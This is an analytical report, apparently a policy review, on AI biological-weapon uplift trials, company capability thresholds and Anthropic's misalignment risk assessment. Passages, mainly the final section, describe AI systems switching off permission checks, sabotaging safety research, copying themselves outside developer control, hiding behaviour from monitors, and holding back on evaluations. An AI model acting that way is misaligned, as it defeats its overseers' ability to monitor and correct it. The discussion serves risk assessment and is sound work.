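| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
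| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction, clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI help. Four of 77 did, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Their forecast that the success rate with AI would be 2.3 times the rate without it may still have been right, because the interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Much of their error was to overestimate what novices could do with or without AI.

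### How large an effect the trial could miss

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. From pilot work, they expected internet users to succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 13% chance of succeeding at all three, but someone who is good at growing cells is also more likely to produce the virus, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 18.8%. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have been very likely to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%.

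The true starting rate turned out to be about a third of that. If AI had doubled a success rate of 6.6%, the AI group would have had about ten successes on average, against five in the control group. But with five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. After allowing for chance variation in both groups, the trial had only about a 29% chance of detecting a true doubling.

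Hong and colleagues give a somewhat higher power, 36%, for a slightly smaller effect, a doubling of the odds. The difference probably comes from the method of calculation. For a tripling of the odds they give 73%, so the trial had about a one-in-four chance of missing even an effect that large.

The usual approximation shows how many people a better trial would need. For a 5% false positive rate and 90% power, the number in each group is

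(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 350

That is 700 people in all, more than four times as many as took part.

The result is still some evidence against AI doubling the success rate. Nine people finished the core tasks, four of them from the AI group. If AI had no effect, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group is about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, each was twice as likely to come from the AI group as from the other group, and the chance of exactly four is about 10%. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore now think there is about a 70% chance that AI had no effect.

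### Signs of partial help

The AI group did better on most other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

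The second comparison deserves less weight than its P value suggests. It leaves out people who dropped out, which can undo the balance that random assignment created if AI affected who stayed. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. They argue that a correction would be too strict because each task measures a different skill. That is a reasonable defence of testing the tasks separately, but it does not remove the extra chance of a false positive.

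Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks after the trial. Their statistical model estimated an effect for each task, pulled those estimates towards a common average, and accounted for differences in participants' overall ability. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

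The direct estimate for completing all three core tasks, from the same model that gave the 1.42 figure, was that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the near-tripling that results from multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three tasks. Assembling DNA, one of the three, was the only one of the five tasks where the AI group did not have the higher success rate.

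The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. These 22 comparisons are closer to four separate pieces of evidence, one for each task with steps, because the steps come in sequence. Anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has passed the first five, so a group that starts well will also lead at many later steps. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 tosses of a coin, which would almost never happen if the coin were fair. Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a "positive trend", which is fair if readers take it as a reason for a larger trial and not as a finding.

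Chat records may explain why early progress did not lead to more completed work. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

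### Better answers at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Experts without AI scored 22.2%.

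The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is about 3.4 times as high. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracy rates grows as the starting rate rises. If novices had answered half the questions correctly without AI, the same odds ratio would correspond to a score of 81% with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

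Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but none of these tests involved handling anything in a laboratory. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people took the multiple-choice and short written tests, so it is uncertain whether other novices would do as well. The comparison with experts is therefore weaker than the publicity from Scale AI, the company that ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, implies. Scale AI wrote that years of study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours".

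AI gave no benefit on one set of problems, a long virology task on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, which would have been to find and explain such a paper. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is right, AI helps most where an ordinary search would fail, and an official cannot predict how much it will help without knowing what a determined person could already find without AI.

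### A smaller trial with an easier task

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the AI group and one of the internet-only group finished the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, four of the AI group and three of the internet-only group had finished it.

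Chance alone would give AI a lead of at least three to one about 26% of the time in groups this small. The totals include one person in each group who finished the procedure but whose sample did not contain the protein. The count of confirmed successes is three to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not rely on significance tests, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where users go wrong. This proved useful in early sessions, when it showed that an AI system that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But an official who needs to know how much AI changes the success rate still needs a comparison of people working with and without it. Random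 assignment can account for variation between people if the groups are large enough.

In the Los Alamos laboratory study, most of the control group eventually succeeded, which left little room for AI to help. In the larger laboratory trial, almost nobody in either group succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI. Such tasks can reveal a large effect but hide a moderate one, as the larger trial showed. A series of increasingly difficult tasks would be a safer choice.

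### Old models, weak users and substitute tasks

A trial tests the AI systems available while it runs. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. The 2025 trial therefore doesn't give a current estimate of what AI adds, though its baseline for novices with the internet should change slowly.

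Users' skill with AI also limits how much uplift a trial can measure. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the systems scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the system diagnose a problem. People who use AI every day may learn to get more from it, which would raise uplift even if the models didn't change.

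It is less clear that practice alone would have changed the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the LLMs more did not have a clearly higher success rate in cell culture. But the estimate was imprecise, and participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of heavier use.

For safety, the trial used harmless substitute tasks. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, divided the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to find supplies, set up the equipment and join the stages together. The 5.2% and 6.6% success rates are therefore not estimates of how often a novice could make a dangerous virus. But a real attacker could also work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow. These differences affect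 the success rate in both groups, and nobody knows whether they would make AI's contribution larger or smaller.

A result for novices also can't be applied to trained people. A biologist can ask an AI system better questions and spot more of its mistakes, but also needs less help. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult project from 1% to 2%, and a trained biologist's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance doubles and the biologist's rises by only half, yet AI adds ten successes per hundred biologists who try and one per hundred novices. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try. METR notes that trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

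### Testing against a threshold

Most of these trials tested whether AI had any effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the effect is large enough to matter. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied 527 people with limited technical education, who wrote plans for fictional attacks but did not carry out any part of them. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

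The study had three groups. One wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Another wrote a plan without AI. The third wrote one with AI from the start. This let the researchers estimate how much AI helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

The study used a decision rule set in advance. AI gives "material uplift" if, on at least one measure, it raises scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for creating plans and for revising them. The study found material uplift for radiological plans but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon added safeguards before wider release.

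Setting a minimum effect size is an improvement because, in a large enough trial, a difference of half a point out of 100 can be statistically significant but have no practical importance. Fixing the rule beforehand also prevents researchers from choosing the measure that suits them after they see the results.

But the rule is better at preventing false alarms than at showing that a model is safe. Suppose AI improves scores by exactly 10 points out of 100. By chance, about half of all studies would estimate a smaller gain, so each comparison would pass at most about half the time. If the two comparisons were independent, both would pass only about a quarter of the time, and studies would usually report a model at the threshold as below it.

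To show that uplift is small, a company needs a different test, in which the upper end of the confidence interval must be below the threshold. If a study estimates a gain of 8 points, with an interval of 2 to 14, the result would count as no material uplift under the rule that Gupta and colleagues used. It would be inconclusive under the stricter test, because the true gain might be 14 points.

The comparison for revised plans has a separate weakness. People who revised their plans had both AI and a second day to think, and no group had a second day without AI. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from the extra time, which would tend to exaggerate AI's effect. However, the requirement that AI must also help people create plans gives some protection against a false alarm.

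The conclusion officials can draw from the 2025 laboratory trial depends on the threshold they choose. The trial's data are consistent with AI adding up to about 7 percentage points to the completion rate. If officials had decided beforehand that only a gain of 10 points mattered, the trial would have shown that mid-2025 models fell short of it under those conditions. With a doubling as the threshold, the trial would have been inconclusive, because the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62. Officials cannot use statistics to settle which threshold is right, because that depends on how many people might try and how much harm a success would do.

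### How people have read the null results

In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon. Its reason, as Peppin and colleagues quote it, was that LLMs provide no information beyond what is already on the internet. But a good tutor can help students pass without telling them anything that is not in the library, by finding the right page and explaining it. The trials were meant to find out whether AI systems help novices in the same way.

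Peppin and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI studies in arguing more broadly that the evidence did not support popular concern about AI and biological risk. They were right that many alarming claims had little evidence behind them, and that knowledge is only one of several things an attacker needs. They also criticised the studies as small and immature, but a study too weak to show that a risk exists is usually also too weak to rule it out. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND's study compared only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

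Counting the results of several such trials still gives little information about the risk. If three independent trials each had a 29% chance of detecting a real doubling, all three would miss it 36% of the time. A reviewer who counted them would then correctly report that none of the controlled studies had found a significant effect, even though the doubling was real.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the larger laboratory trial. Its abstract concludes that mid-2025 LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The data support that conclusion about how many more people finished, but not about the ratio of completion rates. Hong and colleagues do warn readers not to treat the result as an estimate of the worst case.

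The trial is still useful evidence, even though its models were old and its participants were novices. Forecasters had expected about a quarter of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. If a 27% success rate would have been a warning, 5.2% is some reassurance about the same models and the same kind of user. METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. One of the trial's co-authors wrote that account, but the evidence justifies a reduction of about that size.

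The success of novices at a computer does not overturn the laboratory result either. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and that developers must either show that their models do not make dangerous biology easier or add much stronger safeguards. Their data support the claim about expertise, at least for written problems, but they have no data on tacit knowledge, which only a laboratory study can test.

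Such studies are "increasingly used to inform deployment, governance, and safety decisions", according to the abstract of a RAND-led review published by Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs uplift tests. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building some leading benchmarks, and finding staff who can run such a trial is a harder problem than the cost. METR accepts that a company may release a model before the next trial's results are available, because it assumes the company can tighten the safeguards later. That assumption fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back.

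## Company thresholds for biological and chemical danger

AI companies release new models far more often than anyone runs a large laboratory trial, so they have to decide on weaker evidence whether a model is safe to release. Leading developers make this decision under safety policies they wrote themselves. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company requires more safeguards. The company also judges whether its own model has reached a threshold.

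### From test results to a decision

Companies base a threshold on a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, what help they would need and how much harm they could do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which would take much rarer expertise to develop.

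Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes how the company uses test results to reach a decision. Staff and outside experts test several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Specialists write up the results and colleagues comment on them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides how the results change its existing risk assessment. If the safeguards would be adequate even for a model above the threshold, Anthropic may examine less closely whether the model is above it. That saves effort, but outsiders then learn less about what the model can do.

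Many of the tests are rule-out tests. The testers choose a task that any dangerous model should be able to do, so a model that fails it probably lacks an ability an attacker would need. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because a real attack also requires many other things.

In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

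if it fails: (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.3%

if it passes: (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 15%

A model that fails the test is almost certainly not dangerous, while a pass raises the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to 15%. So when a company says it cannot rule out danger, it is reporting that an argument for safety does not hold, which is a much weaker claim than saying that the model is dangerous.

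A model's failure on the test is also less reassuring if the testers didn't get its best performance. If they gave it too little time or the wrong tools, so that a dangerous model would pass only 70% of the time, a model that failed would still have about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

### Precautionary ratings in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include security against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution. The model had done well enough in tests that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with basic science backgrounds to develop such weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) then argued that the new protections met the standard in its policy. The report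 was close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It gave the system a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, and did the same for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the threshold (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

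Both companies therefore acted because they could not rule out danger, and a comparison of expected harms supports that choice. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of adding them, effective safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,000. The decision is the same whether that chance is 5% or 50%.

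However, a company that has already added the safeguards has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. A year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had passed CB-1, so it treated the model as if it had. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, did have CB-1 capabilities.

### When every model passes

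Companies began to give precautionary ratings partly because their tests had become too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests are the easiest to compare across companies, but models score near the maximum on several of them. In the invented example, if harmless models also passed 99% of the time, a pass would leave the chance of danger unchanged at 10%.

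Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored at or near the maximum on a set of long written questions covering all five stages of an attack. The best models scored only about 52% on a harder virology test.

An AI system that scores highly on planning questions may do little to raise the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of three practical steps, which gives an overall chance of 1 in 2,000. A system that made the planning perfect would double that chance, while one that raised the chance of success at each practical step to 20% would multiply it by eight. The most useful tests would therefore measure how much a system helps with the practical steps, but those tests are the hardest to build.

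This is reassuring only to the extent that the practical steps remain hard. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments that rely on attackers lacking tacit knowledge "may create a false sense of security". Anterola and colleagues add that some steps can be done in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try all three has about a 27% chance of succeeding, so an analyst who counts only one route will understate the risk.

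Anthropic has also run uplift trials based on written plans. Participants with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set its warning level at 2 in advance. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be due to chance. If the margin of error was even 0.1, Opus 4.5 could have been above or below the warning level. A model that recognised the trial might also have held back.

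### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not crossed

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to the public and has filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners and has the relevant filters removed. Anthropic thought the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

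The two statements are compatible because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. A model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to novel weapons. A well-resourced team would then be able to complete a project that would otherwise require it to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

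1. Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and raise their chances of success, but speeding up an expert is different from replacing one.
2. World-leading specialists are needed for original ideas and for recovering from serious mistakes, and the model was weak at both.
3. The model therefore cannot replace most kinds of world-class expert, although it may now be able to in a few areas.

The tests gave the second step some support. In the chemistry exercises, the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature without special prompting. Its answers were also worded with equal confidence whether the figures in them were found or made up, so users had to recalculate the figures to check them. A team without an expert might not notice the errors.

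The evidence on the other side came mainly from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six teams had relevant specialist knowledge, and the other three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability because it suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

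With six teams, the result is only modest evidence that specialist knowledge gave no advantage. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, and about one time in twelve if each specialist team were twice as likely as each generalist team to win any given place. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely under the first assumption as under the second. No team worked without AI, so there is no way to tell from the exercise how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. Graders estimated that the plans, which took 16 hours with AI, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

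The third step is the weakest. The definition does not specify how many kinds of expert a model must replace. An attacker needs only one successful project, so replacing experts "in a few areas" could be enough if those areas covered everything that project required. Anthropic would need to show that they do not, which the general finding about most kinds of expertise does not do.

Whether a model can replace an expert may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose ten groups already have the necessary expert and each has a 2% chance of success. A model that tripled their chances without replacing anybody would raise the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.6. A model that replaced the expert and let ten more groups try, each with a 2% chance, would raise it from 0.2 to 0.4. Only the second model would cross CB-2, although the first would add twice as much risk.

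Although Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not crossed the threshold, it still put new filters on advanced biology and planned to give vetted researchers access to the unfiltered abilities. It also conceded that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting those abilities, for example by stealing the model. It put the overall risk from novel weapons at "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". This estimate and the admission about theft are more useful to a government than the verdict on the threshold.

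### A threshold rewritten by the company it binds

Anthropic had recently changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold. In April 2026, a model crossed it if the model could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By June, a model had to be able to replace scarce experts. Mythos 5 might well have met the April definition, since Anthropic said the model could significantly uplift capable attackers.

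Anthropic gave its reason before it published the Mythos 5 decision, in the April card for another model, Claude Opus 4.7. It said that "many models already" gave significant help if the wording was read literally. It thought this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. The complaint is fair, because a company cannot use a threshold to identify its most dangerous models if all its models exceed it. The new wording is also stricter in one respect, because it requires only "catastrophic harm" and not damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

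Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce expertise and excludes other ways it could help. The timing is also a concern, because by April Anthropic already knew how its strongest models performed and could foresee the likely result of the new definition. It could have addressed this concern by judging Mythos 5 under both definitions. It came close to doing so by publishing the finding about significant uplift alongside the verdict, which lets readers apply the old wording themselves.

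Neither version defines "significant" numerically. Earlier versions of the policy named the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that by April 2026 the policy instead called for "a compelling argument" that the model did not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. An argument can include evidence that no single test captures, which is an advantage when the tests are poor. But the company both makes the argument and decides whether it is compelling, and it earns money from the model.

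That interest need not bias every decision. Anthropic restricted biology in Fable 5 even though it had found that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, and this cost some legitimate researchers their access. It said it had made the filters broad rather than precise to launch sooner, so commercial pressure led to more blocking in this case. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised an objection that applies even if companies judge honestly. He told WDBO that they are making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight."

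### What outside reviewers saw

Anthropic's policy also requires regular Risk Reports on all its models. Andrew Liu of SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of the first report, from February 2026. SecureBio described the review as "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The section covered both known and novel weapons and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had already found CB-2 harder to rule out than for earlier models.

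Unredacted access matters because the public version leaves out details that could help an attacker, and the judgement often depends on those details. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an independent assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 decision, cites SecureBio's work as an example of what Anthropic should arrange for every major release. Its reviewers want an outsider to have all the private data behind the decision and to get answers to follow-up questions.

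They had only the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 themselves. They agreed that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but they disputed how well Anthropic had supported the finding:

- Anthropic relied mainly on the subjective judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.
- In one automated test, human participants had up to three hours of expert time, while the model had computing worth about $50. The reviewers thought the humans had two to ten times the resources, so the model may have been capable of more than it showed.
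- Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

The second objection is the most serious for a rule-out test, for the reason given earlier. Anthropic could easily check it by running the test again with a larger budget. If the score hardly changed, the objection would fail.

METR (2026) reviewed a different section of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining its review process and what changed between the two versions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised to review it again if the revisions affected its opinion. This is better than a single verdict because readers can see which criticisms led to changes.

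Even a reviewer who reads everything may see only the dangers the company has thought of. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap the February report missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them screened them too loosely to stop even an unskilled attacker.

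During this period, Anthropic was relying on those filters to justify releasing models it could not rule out as dangerous. When it discovered the gap, it used another Claude model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or authorised testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that no disaster was under way, though the search would have missed any conversation the model failed to recognise as harmful. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

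Filters must also handle skilled users who hide what they are doing. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases from 2026 in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not say that the scientists intended harm. It regarded the cases as evidence of its models' capabilities, which laboratory exercises can only suggest, but not as evidence that anyone would build a weapon.

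### How the companies' definitions differ

Companies define their thresholds differently, so a model can cross one company's threshold and not another's even when the companies agree on the facts. The table gives the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, with Anthropic's newer definition of CB-2.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1 | High | Uplift level 1 |
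| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | Novices | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Upper threshold | CB-2: the model replaces scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the whole process alone | None |

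Because OpenAI compares a model with what was available in 2021, its threshold becomes easier to cross over time. A new model may add nothing to what people can already do with competing models and still be far more helpful than anything available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so it should also reflect how many people might attempt an attack and how the company releases the model. A model that could help novices but was available only to vetted hospitals might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

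Cyberattacks provide a real example. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no response to Mythos Preview's higher score, because the company had dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold that any company could exceed, and a shared way of measuring it. They base the threshold on expected harm, but conclude that nobody can yet set the number for biology. No existing test covers a whole attack, is accepted by several companies and is still hard enough to distinguish between models. There are also almost no past attacks to check an estimate against.

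The proposed threshold would eventually rely on experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each step, combined in a Monte Carlo simulation. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. A doubling in a tenth of the simulation runs would therefore be enough. The model would also have to help with the difficult practical steps.

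This is a sensible design, but companies need not wait for it. They could agree now on which people the lower threshold concerns and which tools to compare a model with, and run one shared exercise on all their models. Even without an agreed limit, governments could then see which model helped most.

### The end of the unconditional pause pledge

A threshold constrains a company only if crossing it without adequate safeguards has consequences. Anthropic's policy used to promise that the company would pause development in that case. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

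Anthropic's reason is that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. In an invented example, three similar companies together create a 3% risk of catastrophe. If one pauses, its customers move to the others and the risk falls only to 2.8%, whereas it falls to 0.3% if all three pause. A company that paused alone would give up its business for a small reduction in risk, and might leave AI development to less careful rivals. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping it in print while expecting to break it.

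The danger in this reasoning, according to Anterola and colleagues, is that when one company weakens the conditions under which it must act, the others come under pressure to do the same. OpenAI also takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses risk, and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if others provide similar protection. If each company waits for the rest, all three continue and the risk stays at 3%, even though each might prefer a joint pause.

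The example supports Anthropic's refusal to promise that it would pause even if its rivals did not, but it does not justify avoiding every firm commitment. Anthropic could promise to pause if named competitors did the same and outside auditors confirmed it. That promise would hardly restrict Anthropic while the others refused, and it would give them a reason to agree.

The new policy did add some obligations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that Risk Reports are due every three to six months and are meant to cover all the risk from a model, including risk that competitors' models already pose. But the policy commits Anthropic only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review of the reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to demand an outside audit of a Risk Report but had not used it by mid-August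 2026.

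## Assessing the risk from misaligned AI systems

Biological thresholds cover the risk that people will use a model to do harm. Developers also have to consider misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Many of the known examples are minor. For instance, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, might switch off a permission check because the check is slowing its work.

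Anthropic rates a far more serious risk. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, describes an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide what it is doing. Such a system could do something that would "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways this might happen, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that help a future model, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. No AI system has caused such a catastrophe, so assessors can't base their estimates on how often it has happened.

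### Aims, abilities and safeguards

An assessor has to estimate whether the model has harmful aims, whether it could act on them, and whether safeguards would stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that a model has a harmful aim, a 10% chance that it could carry out a harmful plan if it had one, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall chance is

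0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. The last two figures are likely to rise together, because a model that can carry out a long plan without mistakes is probably also better at getting past a monitor.

Anthropic's August report uses words for these quantities instead of numbers, and rates three kinds of misalignment separately.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that the models have it | Harm it would tend to cause | Chance that safeguards fail |
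|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed, such as breaking rules to finish a task | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with chance) | Low |

Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave, and its argument relies on the known misbehaviour being minor. It is less confident that it could stop a model that was severely misaligned in most situations, so it argues mainly that no such model exists. Much of the evidence is that nobody has seen one, which is good evidence only if such a model would have been noticed. Anthropic's argument therefore begins with the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

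Anthropic gives four reasons for doubting that severe, widespread misalignment exists. Earlier models trained in similar ways showed no sign of it, it would probably not arise unless someone trained for it, it would have appeared during training, and the alignment tests would have found it. If each reason had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be 0.16%. But most of them assume the model cannot hide its behaviour. If there is a 10% chance that it can, and all four reasons would then fail, the chance that all four are wrong is at least 10%, more than sixty times as high.

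### Evidence from tests, training and real use

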